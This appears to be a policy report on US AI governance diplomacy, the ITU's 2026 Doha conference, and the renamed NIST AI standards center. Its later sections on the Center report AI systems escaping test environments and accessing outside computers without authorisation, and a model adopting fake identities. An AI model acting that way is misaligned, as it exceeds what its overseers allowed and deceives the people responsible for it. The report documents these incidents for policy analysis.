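The Action Plan told the State and Commerce departments to use the US position in international bodies to promote American approaches to AI governance and counter authoritarian influence. Over the next 16 months, US officials more often argued that these bodies should do less about AI. The United States voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI, began leaving dozens of international organisations, and asked ITU members to bar the agency from work on AI governance. But it stayed in the ITU and SC 42, and an American won a second term as head of the ITU with 164 of 173 votes.

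### Opposition at the United Nations

Until 2025 the United States helped write the UN's texts on AI. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote (*The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution*, 2024). That July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries develop AI.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed to create a 40-member scientific panel on the effects and risks of AI, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments. Neither can issue binding rules. Even so, Kratsios told the Security Council on September 24 that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". A day earlier, Trump had promised the General Assembly an international effort to enforce the biological weapons ban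 using an AI verification system. He was evidently willing to cooperate on a specific danger, at least if Washington led the work.

When the Assembly voted on the panel on February 12, 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the panel would let every country take part "on an equal footing", whatever its technological capacity, AP reported. That offer is attractive to governments without AI laboratories of their own, and the United States had no competing proposal for them.

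The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. The meeting lasted two days, and the next will be in New York in May 2027, according to Aragba-Akpore (2026), a columnist who covers telecommunications in Africa. The Geneva meeting took place in the same week as the ITU's AI for Good summit, and ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026) reports that the week's events drew more than 12,000 participants from 177 countries. By then the ITU, a standards body, also regularly hosted discussions of AI governance, which helps to explain what the United States proposed in Doha four months later.

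Trump hardened the American position on September 22, 2026, when he told the General Assembly that international control of AI was a "globalist scheme" (CNA, *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight*, 2026). He also compared warnings about AI safety to warnings about climate change, which he dismisses (The New Indian Express, *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI*, 2026).

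American opposition to the panel and the Dialogue was a kind of advocacy, and it matched the Action Plan's criticism of burdensome regulation. It did much less to counter Chinese influence. Both went ahead anyway, and China was not among the countries that voted against the panel.

### A testing network with a new name

The United States continued to cooperate with allies on testing. In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as its coordinator. The new name dropped "safety", as Lutnick had when he renamed the Institute six months earlier, and described work the Center was still supposed to do.

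The members' work has been technical. In July 2025 they published a joint exercise that tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or created cybersecurity risks. NIST also announced the members' list of key practices and open questions for evaluations.

The network was the closest example in this period of the cooperation among like-minded countries that the Action Plan supported. Its participants can compare methods without first agreeing on what governments should regulate.

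### The January 2026 withdrawals

On January 7, 2026, Trump signed a memorandum directing the government to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them UN bodies. Many dealt with climate, energy or development. A few had some connection with technology:

- the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that support human rights on the internet;
- the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise, which helps countries to improve their cybersecurity;
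- the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which supports the Internet Governance Forum;
- UN Trade and Development, which supports a UN commission on science and technology.

The memorandum left out the ITU, the OECD, ISO and IEC. ANSI, rather than the government, holds the American membership in ISO and IEC.

None of the 66 organisations is an important source of AI standards, so the direct effect on standards was small. The indirect effect may be larger, because the United States gave up its place in the Freedom Online Coalition, whose members coordinate their positions on digital rights and already shared its concerns about censorship. The administration was also leaving UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, whose members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021.

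The G20 is one of the six organisations that the Action Plan names. The United States boycotted the G20 summit in Johannesburg in November 2025 as part of a wider dispute with South Africa, so no American official argued for the plan's approach there. The other members adopted a declaration without American agreement, and it covered AI among many other subjects.

### The summit in New Delhi

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios repeated the administration's rejection of global AI governance. Guterres, also there, promoted the scientific panel as the start of a "practical architecture" for cooperation. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said there was "huge consensus" on the summit's declaration and hoped more than 80 countries would endorse it, according to Common Dreams, a progressive American news site.

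The United States and China both signed the New Delhi statement. A year earlier in Paris, the United States had refused to sign a similar one. The New Delhi text relies on voluntary initiatives and creates no regulator, so the administration could endorse it without changing its policy. The signature suggests that American officials objected more to rules and permanent institutions than to joint statements, and that the US vote against the scientific panel days earlier was a deliberate choice about the UN's role.

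### The American campaign for the ITU

Washington paid much more attention to the ITU than to most UN agencies. Rubio had endorsed Doreen Bogdan-Martin, its American secretary-general, for re-election about a year before other governments needed to choose. In the formal nomination, which ITU's *Candidacy for the post of Secretary-General* reproduces, the US mission in Geneva asked members to re-elect her at the Plenipotentiary Conference, which the ITU's member states hold every four years.

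The United States supported Bogdan-Martin but also demanded that the ITU limit itself to its traditional work. In November 2025 Olivia Trusty, a US telecommunications regulator, told an ITU conference on development that the United States wanted the agency to deliver on its "clearly defined core mandates". She described standards and radio frequency management as important work, and called Bogdan-Martin "the right leader for this moment".

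Other countries used the same conference to expand the ITU's work on AI. Governments adopted an Egyptian resolution under which the ITU will provide technical assistance and training, especially in developing countries. Egypt first had to answer objections from several countries and regional groups, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development*. China led work on an Asia-Pacific proposal about ITU standards for AI safety and trustworthiness. *New Res (AI)*, a page from APT, the region's telecommunications organisation, lists a contact at China Telecom as the leader, with help from India, Malaysia and Iran.

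Some members of Congress wanted a more organised American effort. A bill in the US House of Representatives (2026) would make the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy responsible for coordinating diplomacy before the Doha conference. The ambassador would promote candidates who support US aims on security, "digital freedom" and standards, and would consult American companies. The Action Plan's single sentence of instruction doesn't include this kind of detail.

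### What Washington and Beijing proposed in Doha

In March 2026 the United States began its preparations for the conference by proposing to leave the ITU's founding treaties unchanged. It argued in *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026) that members could adjust policy more easily through resolutions. Resolutions can be used to direct the work of the ITU's staff, and governments don't have to ratify them.

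In late October the United States made 14 more proposals, listed in the ITU's *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). Several were about management, and one was about how the ITU processes requests for satellite frequencies. The tenth, the important one for AI, would amend Resolution 214, which members adopted in Bucharest in 2022 as the basis for the ITU's work on the subject.

Anthony Rutkowski, a telecommunications consultant, described the amendment in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a commentary published a week before the conference. It would make three changes:

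- replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence";
- remove references to shared concerns about the technology;
- prohibit ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics.

The United States, acting alone, proposed cutting back Resolution 214, a text it had helped to create. The resolution combined a proposal from the United States and Canada with one from European governments. Rutkowski counted five other proposals to amend it in 2026 and called all of them modest. China made one jointly with two developing countries, Viet Nam and India, the latter of which competes with China for influence in Asia. The others came from Australia and from groups of African, Arab and European states.

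The ban would have left room for purely technical standards, which the administration supports. But the ITU does not neatly separate technical standards from policy. The ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) divides the agency's AI work into three areas, one of which is "Standards and Policy". The street light standard that the ITU adopted in 2019 shows why the two are hard to separate. Its drafters could describe video monitoring as a technical feature, whereas critics wanted to discuss who would be watching whom.

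A ban on work about ethics might have made that discussion harder. The Action Plan criticized Chinese companies for shaping standards for facial recognition and surveillance, yet privacy and human rights are among the best reasons to object to such standards. An American engineer could still oppose a draft standard because it was insecure or badly designed, but would have a weaker case for asking the ITU to study how it would affect the people under surveillance.

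### The elections

ITU member states re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin as secretary-general on November 12, with 164 of 173 votes (Pham, *ITU re-elects Doreen Bogdan-Martin for second term as secretary-general*). Neenan (2026), in *Bogdan-Martin Re-Elected to Lead ITU*, called her "the U.S.'s preferred candidate". In 2022 she had won 139 votes against a Russian opponent.

Bogdan-Martin had no opponent this time, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. In August 2025, Mok had thought China might be confident enough to nominate a challenger from a developing country, and that Trump's trade policies could make the race difficult for the United States. Neither happened, and governments that disagreed with Washington about tariffs or the UN were still willing to support an American with a long career at the ITU.

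The result is better evidence of Bogdan-Martin's standing than of American influence. A secretary-general manages the agency and its staff on behalf of all members and does not draft standards. Bogdan-Martin has also promoted AI for Good and a broad role for the agency in AI, which the US amendment would have narrowed. Having an American in the post protects the United States from a hostile leader, but it cannot make up for missing American engineers in the study groups.

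ITU members re-elected China to the Council, which governs the ITU between conferences, and re-elected its candidate to the board that interprets radio rules, according to China's state radio service in Hindi. Russia failed to win a seat on either body, receiving 72 votes for the Council and 58 for its radio board candidate, according to EconoTimes' *Russia Fails to Win ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board Seats* (2026). *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) instead emphasised that women would lead the agency.

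Most governments seem to have been willing to deny Russia a seat, but they did not treat China as an outcast. So the United States will probably have to persuade them that a particular Chinese proposal is bad rather than rely on general suspicion of China.

### What the conference decided about AI

The conference ended on November 27 with an agreement to expand the ITU's work on AI (Arete News, *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications*, 2026). The 179 participating states agreed to promote secure and interoperable AI and support the development of international AI standards (Gibson, *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, 2026). They also promised to help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI.

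| Subject | What the United States wanted | What the ITU announced |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A second term for Bogdan-Martin | Members re-elected her |
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" | The announcement refers to "AI" |
| Governance, regulation and ethics of AI | A ban on ITU work in support of them | They are not among the main AI priorities announced |
| Technical standards | A focus on core work, including standards | Support for international AI standards |

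The third row is the hardest to interpret. Delegates may have accepted part of the American amendment, or the ITU may have chosen cautious wording for its announcement. The summary mentions only security, interoperability, standards and skills, which is fairly close to what Washington wanted the ITU to do. But leaving "governance" out of a summary is not the same as banning it in a resolution. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that the ITU posted the provisional text of the agreements on the last day and restricted access to authorised users. Of the states that attended, 158 signed the final agreements.

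The whole membership also agreed to prioritise the internet of things and "AI-enabled smart sustainable cities", which may benefit China. American organisations barely take part in the study group responsible for these subjects. If that continues, Chinese companies will do much of the drafting.

The United States also opposed making the ITU an internet regulator. Arielle Roth, who heads the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, had promised in February to fight any such attempt, according to Convergencialatina's *United States to fight ITU move to become internet regulator* (2026). Two days before the conference, African countries proposed changes to how the ITU reviews its telecommunications treaty, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Some governments wanted to reopen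 the treaty, and others to stop reviewing it. The ITU did not explain in its closing announcement how members settled the dispute.

### Quieter work in SC 42

The arguments at the UN did not change the American position in SC 42, where Americans still hold the secretariat and the chair. NIST's most relevant initiative is its "zero drafts" pilot, which began in 2025. Committees often take a long time to write the first version of a standard because experts have to agree on its scope and structure as they go. Under the pilot, NIST collects ideas from a wide group of people, writes a preliminary text and offers it to a standards body as a starting point. The early subjects were documentation for AI models and datasets, and methods for testing AI.

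A zero draft has no official status, and a working group in SC 42 could rewrite it completely. Even so, whoever supplies the first text influences which questions the group discusses. NIST's project could give Americans the kind of advantage that Chinese experts have gained by writing vocabularies and roadmaps. It also lets people from small companies comment on a draft without paying to attend years of meetings.

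The project started before the Action Plan appeared, but it is probably a more practical way to act on the plan than another speech against global governance.

### Dealing with China directly

The United States and China can discuss AI outside international organisations. Their officials held a formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Such an agreement is easier to reach than a UN text because it needs only two governments, but for the same reason it is of little use for setting technical standards.

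Contacts between the US and Chinese governments in 2026 did not visibly soften the US position in international bodies. Trump attacked international control in September, and the amendment that would have barred the ITU from work on AI governance followed in October. Both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did dozens of others, but it did not commit them to a common approach to standards.

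### Abandoning forums or choosing them

Mok argued that the United States was leaving a gap that China wanted to fill. In his account, Beijing hopes to move decisions about AI standards into the ITU, where governments vote and companies and civil society have little say. China has tried for decades to move decisions about the internet there too. This becomes easier whenever the United States is absent, because Chinese officials can present themselves as the more dependable partner. China is making the same appeal through its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization to countries that want a larger role in AI governance.

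The administration's case for selective engagement starts by distinguishing talking about AI from shaping the technology. Roth argued in February 2026 that whoever controls communications technology also controls the limits of free expression, and that the struggle now extends to standards bodies. She wanted the United States to lead in those bodies so that foreign governments could not build speech restrictions into the internet, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth Says U.S. Must Lead Global Network Standards to Protect Speech* (2026). On this view, the United States loses little by leaving an organisation that writes no technical standards, and its officials can spend more time on those that do.

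The record partly supports Mok's argument. The United States did not leave any of the main AI standards bodies, and although it was isolated in the vote on the scientific panel, Bogdan-Martin still won overwhelmingly nine months later. The argument is strongest for governance bodies, where an absent country gives up its chance to change the text.

Selective engagement also requires more effort in the forums that remain, and there is little evidence of it. American organisations still contribute little to the ITU's study groups, and Washington's main proposal on AI in Doha was about what the ITU should not do. The proposal might limit a forum in which China is strong, but it does not produce American drafts on smart cities or multimedia. To produce those, American companies would have to send more people to the study groups, and neither the Action Plan nor the Doha proposals gave them a reason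 to.

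## The Center in 2026: lost directors, a publication halt and a second new name

In June 2025 Lutnick gave the Center a large mandate, which included securing US dominance of international AI standards. In 2026 the Center lost two directors in four months, apparently published no model evaluations after July, and was renamed in the autumn. During the same months, AI systems from several American companies escaped their test environments and broke into real organisations' computers, which made safety a political issue again. The White House responded mostly by giving the work to other agencies or leaving it to the companies.

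### Two directors in four months

Collin Burns became the Center's director in April 2026 and lost the job four days later. The Hill reported that the White House pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, which had clashed with the administration (summarised in PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months*, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned on July 20. The Commerce Department gave no reason, but The Hill reported that his appointment was always meant to be temporary.

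Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, has also been the Center's acting director since then. When Fall left, the White House also had no clear lead official on AI, because David Sacks had stepped down in March and Trump had not replaced him.

Burns's dismissal may make it harder to find a permanent director. Many people who know how to test the most advanced models have worked for, or closely with, the few companies that build them. If a connection to Anthropic rules a candidate out, the administration has fewer qualified people to choose from.

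Money is another constraint. Congress gave the Center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's annual budget, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News on November 8. OpenAI, which asked in 2025 that the Institute become the industry's "front door" to the government, has urged policymakers to give the Center more money and support.

### A security order that put other agencies in charge

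On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It set up a process for the government to examine powerful models before their release:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyberattacks.
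2. A developer can ask the government whether an unreleased model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

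Every step is voluntary for developers, and Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a licensing requirement.

The order did not mention the Center and gave NIST's director only a consulting role, on behalf of the commerce secretary. Lutnick had made the Center industry's main point of contact for testing a year earlier, but the order put three other agencies in charge of the most sensitive tests. The White House also left the Center off the list of agencies developing Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, PYMNTS reported.

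There is a good case for giving this work to the NSA, which has far more experience of real cyberattacks than a small unit inside NIST. But the order's tests cover only cyber capabilities. It creates no similar process for biological or chemical risks, or for models that act against their users' wishes, so the Center's agreements with companies still matter for those.

In *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Congressional Research Service warned that the voluntary design could leave gaps if major developers stayed out or the review period proved too short. It also found that the order came with no new money. It saw the order as part of a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making models behave according to human values, to protection against cyberattacks. It noted that the administration had also gone beyond voluntary methods by requiring Anthropic to suspend access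 to a model with advanced cyber capabilities.

Officials finished the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the White House's cyber office later declined to hand over key documents, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

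Secrecy may be sensible for a test of hacking ability, because if the test were public, developers could train models on the questions and attackers could learn which model to use. But a secret test cannot become an international standard, because SC 42's members cannot comment on a classified document and foreign regulators cannot adopt a framework they have not seen.

### The end of published evaluations

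In June 2026, the administration reportedly told the Center to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the news intensified a debate in Washington over who should assess powerful models.

The Center nevertheless published two more evaluations in July, of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The instruction may have applied only to reports on American models, or officials may have made an exception for Chinese ones. Either would suit an administration that wanted to publicize the weaknesses of foreign models. But the July reports also included scores for the best American models, and the administration has not explained its policy.

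Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. By November the Associated Press was saying that the Center had stopped publishing its research. That was slightly too broad, since the Center released draft guidance on measuring uplift later that month. It has continued to publish advice on how to test models but withholds the results of its own tests.

Some results would be risky to publish in full, and companies share unreleased models expecting their secrets to be kept. Britain's AI Security Institute faces the same problems but still publishes. According to Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, one of the institute's reports described an Anthropic model adopting several fake identities.

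The halt also makes the Center's test methods less likely to influence standards, because foreign laboratories cannot see how the methods perform on current models.

### Reporting to the White House

The November 8 Associated Press story also cited two former officials who said the Center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff. The story does not identify the office or explain what informal reporting involves, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the Center.

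Critics worry that the White House could alter or play down findings on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, argued that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should do such work for the public. Others think being closer to Trump could give the Center more prominence and perhaps more money.

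The Center was never well protected from political pressure. It has no statute of its own, Lutnick rewrote its mission in a press release, and the White House had already removed one director. Informal reporting may therefore add little to the White House's power over it. The greater danger is that power combined with the publication halt. In 2025, readers could check Lutnick's claims about DeepSeek against the Center's published scores. If an official softened an unpublished finding, nobody outside the government would know.

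By early December, there was little to support the hope of more prominence and money. When the Associated Press asked about the Center, the White House pointed instead to a new Super Intelligence Force and to a report on risks that Trump had commissioned from his science advisers. Trump had announced the Force in early October, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reports that the Force is meant to coordinate federal AI policy and dealings with industry.

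### "Super intelligence"

Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since the day he launched the Action Plan in July 2025, when he said AI was really "pure genius". He told the UN General Assembly on September 22, 2026, that US documents would now use "super intelligence". *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a State Department official then instructed American diplomats to change the term in all their documents and positions, and to say "SI" in speeches and press material. Kratsios used the new term at the UN the next day.

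The formal order, the White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), followed on September 29. In it, Trump told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI", and to stop acknowledging the old terms wherever the rule applies. The change covers letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reported that existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt.

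The Center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Lutnick's 2025 renaming came with a new list of tasks, but this one seems to have changed only the name.

Agencies have not applied the order consistently. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the State Department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative on AI supply chains, introduces the project as work on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered his state's agencies to keep the old term, so a company that deals with both the federal and California governments now has to use two names for the same technology.

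### What the new term does to shared definitions

International standards depend on people in different countries using terms the same way. SC 42 published its basic vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, in 2022, and later standards such as ISO/IEC 42001 rely on its definitions. NIST's risk management framework uses a definition of an AI system adapted partly from ISO/IEC 22989.

Trump's order defines SI as whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so "SI" in a NIST guide should cover much the same systems as "AI" in ISO/IEC 22989. But AI companies already use "superintelligence", usually for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. Hammond, in *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, adopted Trump's spelling for the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, but reserved it for a narrower class of systems.

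| Where the term appears | Term | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Federal law | Artificial intelligence | Machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set |
| Trump's order | Super Intelligence | The same systems |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | AI system | Engineered systems that produce such outputs, or content, for goals that people set |
| Hammond | Super Intelligence | Persistent, goal-directed agents that exceed human experts in several ways |
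| Common industry use | Superintelligence | A hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities |

A foreign engineer could reasonably think that an American guide to testing "SI systems" does not cover spam filters or programs that schedule hospital beds, although it would cover both in Trump's sense of the term. The term poses another problem for NIST as a measurement agency, because "SI" already stands for the International System of Units, the modern metric system.

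The effect on SC 42 should be small. ANSI is a private organisation, so the order does not bind it, and American experts can keep writing "AI" in working groups. The order is a bigger problem for NIST's zero drafts. If NIST writes one in the new vocabulary, a working group will have to change the term back before the text can fit with other SC 42 standards. A note explaining that the two terms mean the same thing would solve most of the problem, but it would be hard to reconcile with the instruction not to acknowledge the old term.

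The more serious risk is a change in the definition. Trump gave Kratsios 60 days, until November 28, to draft a definition for Congress and advise whether it should replace the one in federal law. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, such as Hammond's, American law and ISO/IEC 22989 would use different terms and cover different systems. That seems unlikely to happen soon. Giella reported that Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in December that Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near the level of true superintelligence.

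### The companies' voluntary accord

On the day he signed the terminology order, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that companies should set up for frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
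- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the others and makes sure problems are fixed.

The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not hack into or access systems in unintended ways. Before that promise, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into outside systems without authorisation during tests, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

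In 2025 Lutnick left autonomous behaviour off the Center's list of "demonstrable risks". By September 2026 companies had accidentally shown that such behaviour can occur, but it returned to federal policy through a promise by the companies rather than a new instruction to the government's testers.

The accord has no legal force, though its text allows for laws or regulations later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

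The value of the accord will depend mostly on the outside auditors. They will need to know what to test, how hard to try and what counts as failure, and the four layers do not specify any of this. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices for AI safety. If they succeed, six American companies will have written a de facto safety standard for the most advanced models, without a vote in SC 42 and perhaps without the Center. Other developers might copy it, but the standard would be hard to present abroad as neutral because the companies would be setting rules for themselves.

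The Associated Press reported that the administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep their promises. Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The same story cites a September Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

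### A chemistry test from the Center's older work

The Center has continued its safety research with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models. On October 28, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark it developed with the Center. It has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and making compounds, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctorate-level expertise checked them.

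DualChem uses realistic chemistry questions with ambiguous purposes, where the same procedure could produce a useful material or a dangerous one. Earlier chemistry tests focused on openly harmful requests. Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached roughly 67%.

The models' judgement was more worrying than their knowledge. Their ratings of a question's danger often differed from the experts'. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered anyway. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

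These results do not measure how much a model would help a beginner make a weapon. That would require comparing people who use a model with people who do not, ideally on practical tasks. Scale also sells testing services to governments, so it gains if officials decide they need more benchmarks like this. Still, the questions are private, and the government itself chose chemistry as the subject.

Scale and the government announced their partnership in February 2025, when the Center was still the AI Safety Institute, so the project lasted through both renamings and every change of director. Scale published the findings, which may be one way for the Center's work to reach the public while its own evaluations remain private.

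### Bills in Congress

The House science committee voted unanimously on June 25, 2026, for a bill that would put the Center into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill, from the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, double the current budget. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the Center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a higher figure. An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

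If a statute established the Center, a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it or rename it with a press release. The law would not necessarily protect the Center's findings from political interference, because that protection would depend on the rules for publishing them and for removing the director.

The bill would also rename the unit again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, replacing "Standards" with "Security." Names are weak evidence of what an agency does, but the change fits events in 2026, when officials and lawmakers argued much more about testing dangerous models than about outvoting China in SC 42.

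Other proposals would regulate companies directly. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, were working in June on a broader draft that would establish the Center in law, add safety provisions for frontier models and override many state AI laws. The Congressional Research Service lists a bill that would require evaluations of certain models before release. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and urged Congress to pause development of advanced systems.

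The proposals would give the government very different amounts of power. Obernolte's bill would strengthen a unit that tests models with their developers' consent, whereas required evaluations would not depend on that consent. Congress had enacted none of these measures by early December. Any that do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.
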